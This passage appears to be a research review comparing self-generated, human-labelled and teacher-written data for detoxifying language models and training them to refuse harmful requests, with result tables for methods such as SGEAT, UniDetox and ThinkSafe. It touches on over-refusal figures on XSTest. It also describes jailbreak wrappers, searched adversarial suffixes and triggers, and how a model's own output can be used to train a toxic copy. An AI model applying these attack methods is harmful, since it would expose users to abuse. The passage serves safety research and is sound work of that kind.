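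On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, SGEAT reduced the probability of toxic output about as much as rejection sampling, a simple output filter. Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged, lets it write up to four continuations, and keeps the first non-toxic one or, if all are toxic, the least toxic. The toxicity probability was 26% on non-toxic openings and 77% on toxic ones with SGEAT, compared with 28% and 78% with rejection sampling. Using both gave 11% and 58%. SGEAT's training on filtered documents avoids the extra computation that rejection sampling needs each time someone uses the model.

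SGEAT reduces toxicity less in larger models. Across all prompts, it lowered toxicity probability by 27 points at 126 million parameters and by 16 points at 530 billion. The reduction from training on filtered web text also shrank, from 20 points to 10, so the problem is not specific to self-generated data. Wang and colleagues lowered the largest model's toxicity probability from 43% to 41% by doubling the number of training documents. Making five passes over the original documents instead of three lowered it to 39%, but the model's average accuracy on nine unrelated tasks fell to 58.8%, compared with 62.6% after three passes and 64.6% before detoxification.

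### Why the human-labelled comments failed

Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 online comments from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment set that people had labelled non-toxic. Toxicity probability over all openings rose from 59% to 61%. Taken at face value, this result counts against human curation, because the Jigsaw set was the only training set in the main comparison with human labels and the only one that made the model more toxic.

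The retained comments were not very clean, since a comment can be curt or sneering without being labeled toxic. Their average score on Perspective API was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for SGEAT's documents and 0.01 for the web text, which was the cleanest 2% of a huge collection. Wang and colleagues also point out that the comments differ in kind from the model's pretraining text, which probably limited their effect.

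Both faults come from reusing a set that people had labelled for a different purpose, so they don't show that people choose or write worse training data than a model does. A fair test would use text that people had either selected as strictly as Perspective API selected the web pages or written as good examples. Wang and colleagues mention a human-written dataset of that kind, which Solaiman and Dennison built to teach a model chosen values, but left it out of their comparison.

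Human-annotated data performs better in a newer comparison, but self-generated data still reduces toxicity the most. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) compares its self-generated dataset with ParaDetox, which relies on human annotation, and DetoxLLM, which relies on an outside model. The test prompts come from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups that includes both subtle and open hostility. Before training, 39.5% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's outputs were toxic. The share fell to 27.8% with ParaDetox, 25.3% with DetoxLLM and 20.0% with the self-generated data.

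Here the human-annotated data clearly worked. The three datasets may also differ in size and style, so the 7.8-point gap can't be attributed entirely to who wrote the text. The worst outputs changed much less than the average. The highest toxicity score was 96.8% before training and stayed above 90% after training on each dataset, including the self-generated one.

### One classifier as both filter and judge

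SGEAT uses Perspective API both to select the model's training documents and to score its output. A model could therefore score well by avoiding whatever the classifier flags, whether or not people find it toxic. To check this, Wang and colleagues asked 187 crowdworkers to rate each model's continuations of 300 openings, with five people rating each continuation. Human and automatic scores correlated closely across models (0.97). People also rated the models trained on their own text as less toxic than those trained on web text at all five model sizes.

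In the human ratings, however, the lead was only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 in Perspective API's scores for the same openings. With only 300 openings, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance at any one model size, although the direction was the same at every size. The crowdworkers also saw only the continuation that Perspective API had scored highest out of 25, so they probably never saw toxic text that the classifier missed.

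The classifier also labels some non-toxic text as toxic. Wang and colleagues found that most human raters disagreed with about 34% of its toxic labels on continuations from a model combining SGEAT with DExperts, a method that adjusts token probabilities during generation. The document with the highest toxicity score in the pretraining corpus, 0.993, was an advertisement for a house-cleaning company in Hertfordshire.

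Classifier errors carry over into the training data. Gehman and colleagues explain that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups and text in African American English. A filter based on such a classifier removes harmless writing by and about these groups along with the abuse, and the detoxified model then gets worse at predicting such writing. Wang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose on sentences about different groups. It rose by 1.6 for sentences about Hispanic people and by 1.2 to 1.3 for the other three ethnic groups. The percentage increases differ only slightly, because the sentences about Hispanic people had the highest perplexity to begin with.

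Results from different years are also hard to compare because Google has changed the classifier over time. For this reason, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran every rival method instead of copying published scores. Even untreated models of similar size can have very different published scores. On non-toxic openings, Wang and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 51% for their 1.3-billion-parameter model, while Tang and colleagues measured 25.6% for GPT-2 XL. Only comparisons within one experiment mean much. Once Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to repeat the original measurements exactly.

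### Self-generated text that raises toxicity

The same procedure can also make a model more toxic. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-2 toxic openings, collected about 130,000 of its continuations, and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on them. The resulting model was highly toxic even on ordinary story prompts, with an average toxicity score of 0.59, compared with about 0.21 for GPT-2 Large.

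The toxic copy was then used to steer GPT-2 Large, whose weights were unchanged. At each step, the system took GPT-2 Large's ten most likely next tokens and favoured those to which the toxic copy assigned low probability. On the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.49 to 0.26. Favouring tokens to which the toxic copy assigned high probability raised the score to 0.58.

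Training a model on its own text thus does not inherently make it safer. The effect depends on what the filter keeps, as it does with web text. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on toxic web pages, toxicity probability on non-toxic openings rose from 48% to 77%. Xu and colleagues' result also means that someone who wants a toxic model can have the model generate the toxic training data instead of finding a dataset. This holds for a model that has not been detoxified. Xu and colleagues did not try it with a detoxified model, which would produce less toxic text to train on.

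Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, turned the idea of a toxic copy into a way of writing training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech and then looked for text that the original model finds likely and the toxic copy finds unlikely. The score of a text x is:

$$
s(x) = \ln p_{\mathrm{base}}(x) - \ln p_{\mathrm{toxic}}(x) \approx (\theta_{\mathrm{base}} - \theta_{\mathrm{toxic}}) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)
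$$

Here θ stands for a model's weights. The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on x moves the weights, and the bracketed term is the direction from the toxic copy's weights back to the original's. Training on a high-scoring text therefore moves the model away from the toxic copy. The approximation is accurate only when the two sets of weights are close. To keep the text readable, Lu and colleagues allowed only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one.

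They sampled 640 short texts in this way and fine-tuned five models on them. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on text sampled from GPT-2 XL without the contrast or the filter. The table gives toxicity probability on ToxiGen statements about people with disabilities, a group the hate-speech examples did not cover. The scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, so they are not comparable with the SGEAT results.

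| Model | Before | After plain GPT-2 XL text | After UniDetox text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 35% | 25% |
| OPT-6.7B | 82% | 59% | 17% |
| Falcon-7B | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 49% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 26% | 33% | 13% |

Text from GPT-2 XL detoxified the larger models at least as well as it did GPT-2 XL itself, except for the chat model, which started out less toxic. This is strong evidence against the view that a model has to write its own training text for the method to work. But detoxification also lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 41.7% to 36.3%, and made the outputs of all five models more repetitive. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) warns that, in a related family of methods, a model whose writing has degenerated can score well on toxicity without having become safer.

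The plain samples are the more puzzling result. On average, training a model on unfiltered samples from itself should do nothing at first, because the samples already match its probabilities and their effects on the weights cancel out:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = 0
$$

Yet GPT-2 XL became less toxic, so something other than selecting clean text must be responsible. Possible causes include training repeatedly on a small number of texts and using a sampling method that cuts off unlikely tokens.

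A simpler explanation for the other four models is that they became more like GPT-2 XL. The three that started out more toxic than GPT-2 XL improved, while LLaMA2-7B-chat, which started out less toxic, got worse. If so, training on plain text from another model moves a model toward that model's level of toxicity, but five models are too few to be sure. The increase in LLaMA2-7B-chat could also come from the fine-tuning itself, since even harmless further training can bring toxicity back. The training text itself was hardly toxic, with an average Detoxify score of 0.008, and even the UniDetox text raised the chat model's toxicity figure to 30% when the learning rate was lower.

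*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses the same hate-speech collection and ToxiGen with newer models, from the Qwen2.5 family, so the test data has changed much less than the models.

### Prompts designed to cause toxic output

Besides openings that are natural sentences, Xu and colleagues tried adversarial triggers, near-nonsense strings that other researchers had found by automated search and that make GPT-2 produce racist text. They generated 50 samples from each of ten triggers. The original GPT-2 wrote toxic text in 63.6% of samples, and the version steered away from the toxic copy did so in 4.6%.

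This apparently strong resistance was tested only with triggers found by searching against the original GPT-2. A real attacker would search again for triggers that work on the steered version, which nobody did here. The protection also came from steering the output, not from training the model on clean text, so someone with the weights could leave out the steering.

In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran the harder test, with a new search against each model. They took 100 openings from RealToxicityPrompts whose original endings were highly toxic. For each opening, an algorithm searched for a suffix that would make the model more likely to produce that ending. They tested three versions of Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model. One was untreated, one was trained with DPO on human preferences, and one was trained with IF-Guide, which identifies the tokens in the training data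 that contribute most to toxicity and penalises the model for predicting them.

| Pythia-410M version | Toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts | Attack success rate with a searched suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.5% | 39–43% |
| DPO on human preferences | 40.3% | 39–43% |
| IF-Guide | 8.5% | 22% |

DPO lowered the benchmark score by 17 points but made almost no difference under attack. A moderate improvement in toxicity probability, about the size of SGEAT's, can evidently disappear when someone searches for a prompt that defeats it. IF-Guide's much larger improvement partly carried over. With 100 openings, the gap between 22% and roughly 40% is too large to be due to chance, but it was measured on only one small model.

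The model that failed to improve under attack was trained on human preferences, so the result also counts against the assumption that human-curated data protects better. Coalson and colleagues did not test a model trained on its own filtered text, so their experiment can't show whether such a model would do better or worse. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) likewise reports both toxicity scores and jailbreak tests, for a method that removes toxic directions from a model's internal representations.

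The experiments with SGEAT and UniDetox did not include a search of this kind, and they did not measure what happens when the detoxified models are fine-tuned again. The experiments on the chat models LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used hostile statements as prompts, but no harmful requests. Such requests are needed to test whether training a chat model on its own refusals makes it easier to jailbreak.

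## Self-generated against human-labelled preference data on harmful prompts

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues ran the closest direct comparison of self-generated and human-labelled data on harmful requests. Each of their six models complied with these requests less often after training on its own answers than on human-labelled ones. This is evidence against the worry that self-generated data makes a model easier to break. However, the requests had no adversarial wording, and the experiment changed who judged the training answers as well as who wrote them.

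### Seven sources of preference pairs

The six models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each one on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF (SafeRLHF for short). They then trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The prompts were always the same 10,000 from SafeRLHF, but the pairs came from one of seven sources:

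- The model answers each prompt several times, and a reward model picks the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. These are the self-generated pairs.
- Both answers and the human labels come from SafeRLHF. These are the human-labelled pairs.
- The chosen answer is the one people preferred in SafeRLHF, and the rejected answer is the model's own.
- The chosen answer is by GPT-4o, and the rejected answer is the model's own.
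- The chosen answer is by a larger open model, and the rejected answer is the model's own.
- A reward model picks the best and worst from answers by all six models.
- A reward model picks the best and worst from answers by eleven models: the same six, four larger open models and GPT-4o.

The test used 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the three sources that matter most. ASR here is the share of answers that GPT-4o graded 5, the worst grade.

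| Model | Self-generated pairs | Human-labelled pairs | Human-chosen answer, own answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 22% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 27% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 25% | 56% |
| Qwen2-7B | 27% | 35% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 41% | 68% |
| Average | 14% | 26% | 57% |

Three small Alpaca models wrote the answers in the human-labelled pairs. Ji and colleagues had them answer each prompt once at default settings and ten more times with more random sampling. They kept answers that differed from one another, and 28 annotators labelled them with help from AI. Wang and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model among the models that wrote answers, but Ji and colleagues used it only to write prompts. The comparison is therefore between a model's own answers and answers by other small models.

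The source of the preference data barely affected general abilities. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the six models on new pairs built from 10,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. For each model, average accuracy on five standard tests differed by at most two percentage points between sources. Scores on individual tests varied more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on the MMLU exam after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, 43% with self-generated pairs and 37% with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones. These models were not the ones tested on AdvBench, so the results don't show how the safety training affected general abilities. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal.

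### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the bad results to pairs whose two answers come from different sources. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, that model can lower its training loss by sounding more like GPT-4o, whether or not its answers become safer.

The DPO loss makes this shortcut easy to take because it depends on the log-probability of whole answers, which adds up over all their tokens. With β = 0.1, the value used here, the loss falls to 0.01 when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 46 nats. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the model could reach that gap through a slight change of style throughout the text that makes each token of the chosen answer 12% more likely and each token of the rejected one 11% less likely.

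A refusal, in contrast, usually shows in the first few words. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2025 paper, describes POET, a variant of DPO that makes use of this by giving more weight to the opening tokens. Trained on SafeRLHF pairs, a Mistral 7B model gave safe answers 82.1% of the time with POET and 45.2% with ordinary DPO. The same human-labelled data can evidently produce a much safer model when training emphasises the opening tokens.

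The training curves in *More is Less* are consistent with the model learning a shortcut. When GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen responses, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, but the model remained unsafe. With self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped in self-generated pairs. Across all the models and sources, ASR was high where the classifier separated the answers almost perfectly and lowest where it did moderately well. ASR was above that minimum where the classifier could hardly tell the answers apart, perhaps because those pairs carried too little information about safety.

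This correlation is only weak evidence that style was responsible. If every chosen answer refused and every rejected answer complied, a classifier could also separate them perfectly, yet the pairs would teach the right behaviour. Testing whether style was responsible would require changing the style while keeping the content the same.

Wang and colleagues tried something close to this with the human-chosen answers, for which ASR had been 51%. They tested three surface differences:

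- Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers changed ASR to 49%.
- Removing stray formatting, such as list symbols and speaker labels, changed it to 60%.
- Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both answers as equally relevant to the prompt changed it to 53%.

With only 100 prompts, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance could produce. The model may have picked up subtler features of style, or style may not be the main problem.

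### Rejecting a model's own refusals

Two of the seven sources, the human-labelled pairs and the pairs that reject the model's own answer, use the same chosen answers, those people preferred in SafeRLHF, and differ only in the rejected answer. Changing the rejected answer raised average ASR from 26% to 57%. By comparison, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that replacing only the rejected answer changed scores on general tasks by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

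A difference in style could explain this large effect, but so could bad labels. The models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples before DPO began, so some of their own answers were presumably good refusals. In three of the sources, the model's own answer is always the rejected one, even when it is a good refusal. If a model kindly declined to write a cruel joke about a classmate's stutter, DPO would make that refusal less likely. The chosen answer might also be unsafe, because both answers in some SafeRLHF pairs are harmful and the annotators still had to prefer one.

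*InCo-DPO* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for general tasks. Training gave worse results when the chosen answer always came from a stronger outside model and the rejected one from the model being trained than when both came from the model being trained. This may be because the model's own answer was sometimes better than the outside model's.

The two sources that pool answers from many models use a reward model to pick the winner, so a good refusal by the model itself can be chosen. Average ASR was 28% with the pool of six models and 22% with the pool of eleven, compared with 54% to 57% for the three sources that always reject the model's own answer. Mixing writers therefore does much less damage than always rejecting the same writer's answer. It's still unclear whether style or bad labels cause the damage, because pooling also makes the writer's style a poorer guide to which answer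 wins.

A better test would keep both GPT-4o's answer and the model's own, and use a reward model to choose between them. Wang and colleagues describe this variant in their methods but don't include it in their full table of safety results.

### The writer or the labeller

The smaller gap, between 14% for self-generated pairs and 26% for human-labelled ones, could come from who wrote the pairs or who labelled them, since both changed.

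The pooled answers, which the reward model labelled, did about as well as the human-labelled pairs, with average ASRs of 28% and 22%. They should have done better if the self-generated data's advantage came only from the reward model labelling more accurately than the annotators. This suggests that having the model write its own answers helped, although the pooled answers also differ from those in SafeRLHF. A direct test would have people label the self-generated pairs, or have the reward model relabel the SafeRLHF pairs. Human judgement probably shaped the reward model too, since such models usually learn from human preferences.

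The early fine-tuning on SafeRLHF also makes the results harder to interpret. Every model learned from that human-curated dataset before it wrote any training answers, so the experiment compares adding self-generated data with adding more human-curated data. The full results table also has no ASR for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether a model that ended at 64% became less safe during DPO or just failed to improve.

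Cleaning the human-labelled pairs might also have improved their performance. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that tried this with Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF. After fine-tuning on safe answers, the model trained with DPO on either the human-labelled pairs or its own answers, labelled by a reward model. When training on its own answers, it could repeat the process, writing new ones after each round. Separate models scored the results for safety and helpfulness.

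| Data for DPO | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Self-generated pairs, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Self-generated pairs, two rounds | 99.7% | −3.27 |

One round of training on self-generated pairs made models safer than training on the raw human-labelled pairs, as in *More is Less*, but less safe than training on the cleaned ones. Self-generated data came out ahead of the cleaned pairs only after a second round with fresh answers. The ranking in *More is Less* may therefore depend on the use of uncleaned pairs. The safest models were also the least helpful, so some of the extra safety may have come from refusing more often.

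Human labels and a model's own answers can also be combined. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model uses self-generated text even when the reward model was trained on human preferences. In the same experiment, this method produced 99.5% safe answers and a helpfulness score of 1.69.

### Plain requests and clever prompts

Wang and colleagues call AdvBench a jailbreaking test set, but they describe no adversarial wording, and the example they print is a plain request for a hacking script. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which presents the requests in the set as ones that most aligned models refuse when asked directly. The attack in that paper added extra text to the request. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that without such text, AdvBench measures how often a model complies before anyone tries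 to get around its training.

A model can refuse plain harmful requests and still be extremely vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 0% on 520 plain AdvBench requests. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the same model had an ASR of 92% on prompts from Rainbow Teaming, a method that automatically searches for many different kinds of adversarial prompt. So the low ASRs in *More is Less* are good evidence about ordinary refusals, but not about how the models would respond to a determined attacker.

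Training on data that contains adversarial prompts can make a model much harder to jailbreak. After fine-tuning on synthetic data from Rainbow Teaming, Llama-2-7B-chat's ASR fell from 92% to 0.3%. The fine-tuned model was also much more robust when *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* repeated the search against it. This experiment didn't compare answers from different writers, but it suggests that the choice of training prompts may matter at least as much as who writes the answers.

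### Keyword counts and small samples

Wang and colleagues also count successful attacks by keyword ASR, the share of answers that contain none of a list of common refusal phrases. Averaged over the six models, this measure ranks the seven sources differently from GPT-4o's grades.

| Source of pairs | ASR judged by GPT-4o | Keyword ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 14% | 54% |
| Pool of eleven models | 22% | 36% |
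| Human-labelled | 26% | 74% |
| Pool of six models | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o chosen, own answer rejected | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model chosen, own answer rejected | 55% | 85% |
| Human-chosen, own answer rejected | 57% | 86% |

By keyword ASR, self-generated pairs still beat human-labelled pairs on five of the six models and did two points worse on Llama-2-7B. But pairs from the pool of eleven models beat self-generated pairs on five models and tied on the sixth. The claim that a model's own answers give the safest result therefore depends on GPT-4o's grades.

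Keyword ASR is the cruder measure. After training on human-labelled pairs, 90% of Mistral-7B-v0.1's answers contained no refusal phrase, yet GPT-4o gave only 4% of them a harmfulness grade of 5, and the average grade was 1.4. GPT-4o must have graded most of the answers as nearly harmless. The model may have refused in unusual words, or its answers may have been too vague to be useful.

GPT-4o's grades have problems too. The grading rules follow *What is in Your Safe Data?*, which lowers the harmfulness grade of repetitive or overly vague answers, so a model that has become worse at writing can look safer. GPT-4o can also grade harshly, as in the hacking-script example, where it gave a 5 to three answers that described what such a script would do but contained no code.

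With only 100 requests, some of the gaps are within the range of chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, with ASRs of 16% and 27%, the standard error of the difference is:

$$
\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{100} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{100}} \approx 0.058
$$

The 11-point gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance of about two. Of the six models, only Llama-2-7B (2.3) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (4.7) have gaps above it. The 48-point gap between self-generated pairs and pairs that reject Llama-3.1-8B's own answers is about eight standard errors, too large to be chance.

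The agreement between the six models is stronger evidence than any single gap. If each model's gap were equally likely to go in either direction, all six would agree by chance one time in 32. That figure assumes the results are independent, which is not fully true because all the models answered the same requests.

Many AdvBench requests also resemble one another, which is why *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) uses a filtered set of only 50. If the first 100 requests carry as much information as 50 distinct ones, the standard error for Llama-3.1-8B rises to about 8 points, and the gap shrinks to 1.4 standard errors. Comparing the two versions of the model request by request could be more precise, because both answered the same requests.

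The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. *What is in Your Safe Data?* reports that five runs of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on the same full set of harmless instructions gave a mean ASR of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. DPO may vary less, but Wang and colleagues report only one figure for each combination of model and source. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) used 50 requests, did not fully repeat its experiment, and does not claim statistical significance.

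### Repeats with other preference data

Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison using 10,000 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and the self-generated pairs again gave the lowest attack success rate. They published the results as a chart without numerical values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF tried to draw harmful answers out of a model and then picked the more harmful one. Safety training uses the other answer as the chosen one. Wang and colleagues note that a single model with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the answers, so the writer's style should not reveal which answer is chosen. If self-generated pairs still work better in the repeat, style can't be the whole explanation. The model may learn more from answers it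 would actually give, or the reward model may be a better labeller than the crowdworkers.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* also includes a test on HH-RLHF, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model scored Llama-2-7B at 0.678 after training on its own answers and 0.611 after training on the dataset's human-labelled pairs. The difference was very small in GPT-4's comparisons with the model before DPO, where the two versions were preferred 54% and 53% of the time, respectively.

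Self-generated pairs do not always work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. One used the model's own answers, with a good refusal as chosen and its harmful answer as rejected. The other two used pairs from existing datasets. The paper's explanation is that DPO's training metrics compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, while the model's behaviour depends on which word it produces first when it generates freely. Training can make a refusal much more likely relative to a harmful answer, and the model may still begin with the harmful one. The metrics can therefore look good when training has failed, even if both answers come from the same model.

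Outside safety, the better source of preference data depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate after DPO on its own answers was 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding, but about 3 points lower in creative writing and personal recommendations. Safety results may vary as well. For reasoning models, *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that stronger teachers lower the attack success rate much more than self-distillation.

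### Answers that people actually wrote

Both SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF contain model-written answers, so neither can show how self-generated text compares with human writing. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, did use human-written answers, though to harmless questions. They took Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and made other versions with answers from language models. They fine-tuned two Llama-3.1 chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the different versions. This tests whether fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakens refusals, and whether it matters if a person or a model wrote the answers.

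The human answers were much less predictable to the smaller model. Its median perplexity was 7.04 on human answers, 2.60 on answers by other models of similar size and 1.32 on its own answers. The human answers were also about a third as long as the model-written ones.

Schaffelder and Gatt tested the fine-tuned models on harmful questions, both plain and combined with published jailbreak prompts. The original 70-billion-parameter chat model graded each answer's harmfulness and quality separately, from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on either human-written or model-written data weakened refusals. The smaller model gave many harmful answers after training on human answers, but they were of low quality. Training on its own answers preserved its writing quality, which made its harmful answers potentially more useful to an attacker.

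To capture this, Schaffelder and Gatt counted answers that scored at least 4 on both scales. They tested four versions of the smaller model: the original and those trained on its own answers, on answers from several models and on human answers. With jailbreak prompts, 39.4% of all four versions' answers met this standard. The version trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of the answers that met it, compared with 25% if each version had produced an equal share.

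By this measure, self-generated data made the smaller model more dangerous under jailbreak prompts, though the training answers contained no refusals to learn from. But among the versions of the larger model trained on a single model's answers, the one trained on the larger model's own answers gave dangerous answers less often than the one trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's.

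## A model's own answers against a teacher's answers on jailbreak prompts

*More is Less* found favourable results for self-generated data on plain harmful requests. Jailbreak prompts are harder because they wrap the same kinds of request in a story, a role or a piece of code. On these prompts, reasoning models trained on their own refusals have mostly been safer than models trained on two well-known teacher-written datasets. The advantage is much less consistent when the teacher is given the same instructions as the model. Several of the safest models also refuse many harmless prompts.

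### ThinkSafe and two teacher-written datasets

Most of these experiments take prompts from WildJailbreak, for training, testing or both. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes it as a set of harmful and harmless requests, some stated directly and some rephrased as jailbreaks. Language models wrote the jailbreak versions, using tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots. A good model has to tell the harmful jailbreak versions from the harmless ones. For example, a harmful prompt might ask for a cruel joke about a classmate's stutter as dialogue for a school play, while a harmless one might ask for a scene in the same play where friends defend the classmate.

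In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve reasoning models available in early 2025, and none did well on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1, a large model often used as a teacher, responded safely to 84.7% of plain harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark, but to only 62.8% of jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

Lee and colleagues ran the main test of ThinkSafe on seven reasoning models. Four are Qwen3 models, and three are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model trained on its own filtered refusals, including the reasoning it wrote before refusing. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe mainly with SafeChain and STAR-1, whose answers and reasoning come from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts.

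| Model | Untreated | SafeChain (teacher) | STAR-1 (teacher) | ThinkSafe (own answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.80% | 49.60% | 50.60% | 37.95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.10% | 43.85% | 46.60% | 29.20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.00% | 39.65% | 35.15% | 7.45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.35% | 36.42% | 29.25% | 7.35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.55% | 46.95% | 49.65% | 40.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.15% | 45.85% | 48.75% | 35.40% |
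| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.70% | 42.45% | 17.60% | 21.15% |

ThinkSafe had the lowest rate of the three on six of the seven models. It also cut the rate on larger models, from 35.05% to 3.45% on Qwen3-14B and from 36.45% to 7.15% on Qwen3-32B, but Lee and colleagues did not test STAR-1 at those sizes.

The exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 was slightly safer than ThinkSafe on jailbreaks and far safer on StrongReject's plain requests, with a harmful-response rate of 3.51% compared with ThinkSafe's 26.52%. The STAR-1 version also refused more harmless questions, rejecting 12% of the safe prompts in XSTest compared with 1.6% for the ThinkSafe version.

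### How much of STAR-1's deficit comes from the training

Lee and colleagues kept STAR-1's original number of examples and passes but trained every method with LoRA, which freezes the original weights. In the original *STAR-1* experiments, Wang and colleagues updated all the weights and got much better results on WildJailbreak.

| Model | STAR-1, all weights | STAR-1, LoRA | ThinkSafe, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
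| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 15.2% | 49.65% | 40.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 12.4% | 48.75% | 35.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 7.2% | 17.60% | 21.15% |

The first column comes from a separate test with 250 prompts, so small differences mean little. But the untreated models' scores differed by no more than five points between the two tests, and both tests used a version of Llama-Guard as the judge, so differences between the tests can't explain the 36-point gap on the 7B model. With full training, the teacher's data produced safer models than ThinkSafe did with LoRA. Nobody has reported results for ThinkSafe with full training, which might also improve it.

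The amount of data matters too. ThinkSafe makes three passes over answers to about 40,000 prompts, while STAR-1 makes five passes over 1,000, so ThinkSafe trains on roughly 24 times as many examples, counting repeats. Lee and colleagues tested whether more prompts would improve SafePath, a method that only trains a model to begin its reasoning with a fixed sentence about safety. Qwen3-8B's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak was 39.45% with SafePath's usual 400 examples and 20.00% with ThinkSafe's prompts. STAR-1 might also improve with more prompts, so its rate of 29.25% on the same model may understate how well training on a teacher's answers can work.

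ThinkSafe's training prompts also come from WildJailbreak, by way of SafeChain, so its models had trained on the kind of jailbreak in the test. That familiarity can't explain all of ThinkSafe's advantage. STAR-1 drew some of its requests from HarmBench, another benchmark in Lee and colleagues' tests, yet on Qwen3-8B ThinkSafe's harmful-response rate there was 9.14%, against 24.42% for STAR-1.

### The instruction to refuse

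The comparison with SafeChain is closer because it uses the same prompts and number of passes, but two things still differ. ThinkSafe uses the model's own answers instead of a teacher's, and it instructs the model to refuse when writing them.

Lee and colleagues' test without the instruction helps separate the two. Like SafeChain, it kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers passed the filter. If a model answers a prompt safely 60% of the time, that prompt has only about an 8% chance of being kept (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

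The table adds SafeChain to the results for Qwen3-8B. The safety average is the mean of the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Safety average |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Teacher's answers (SafeChain) | 29.4% |
| Own answers, no instruction | 21.3% |
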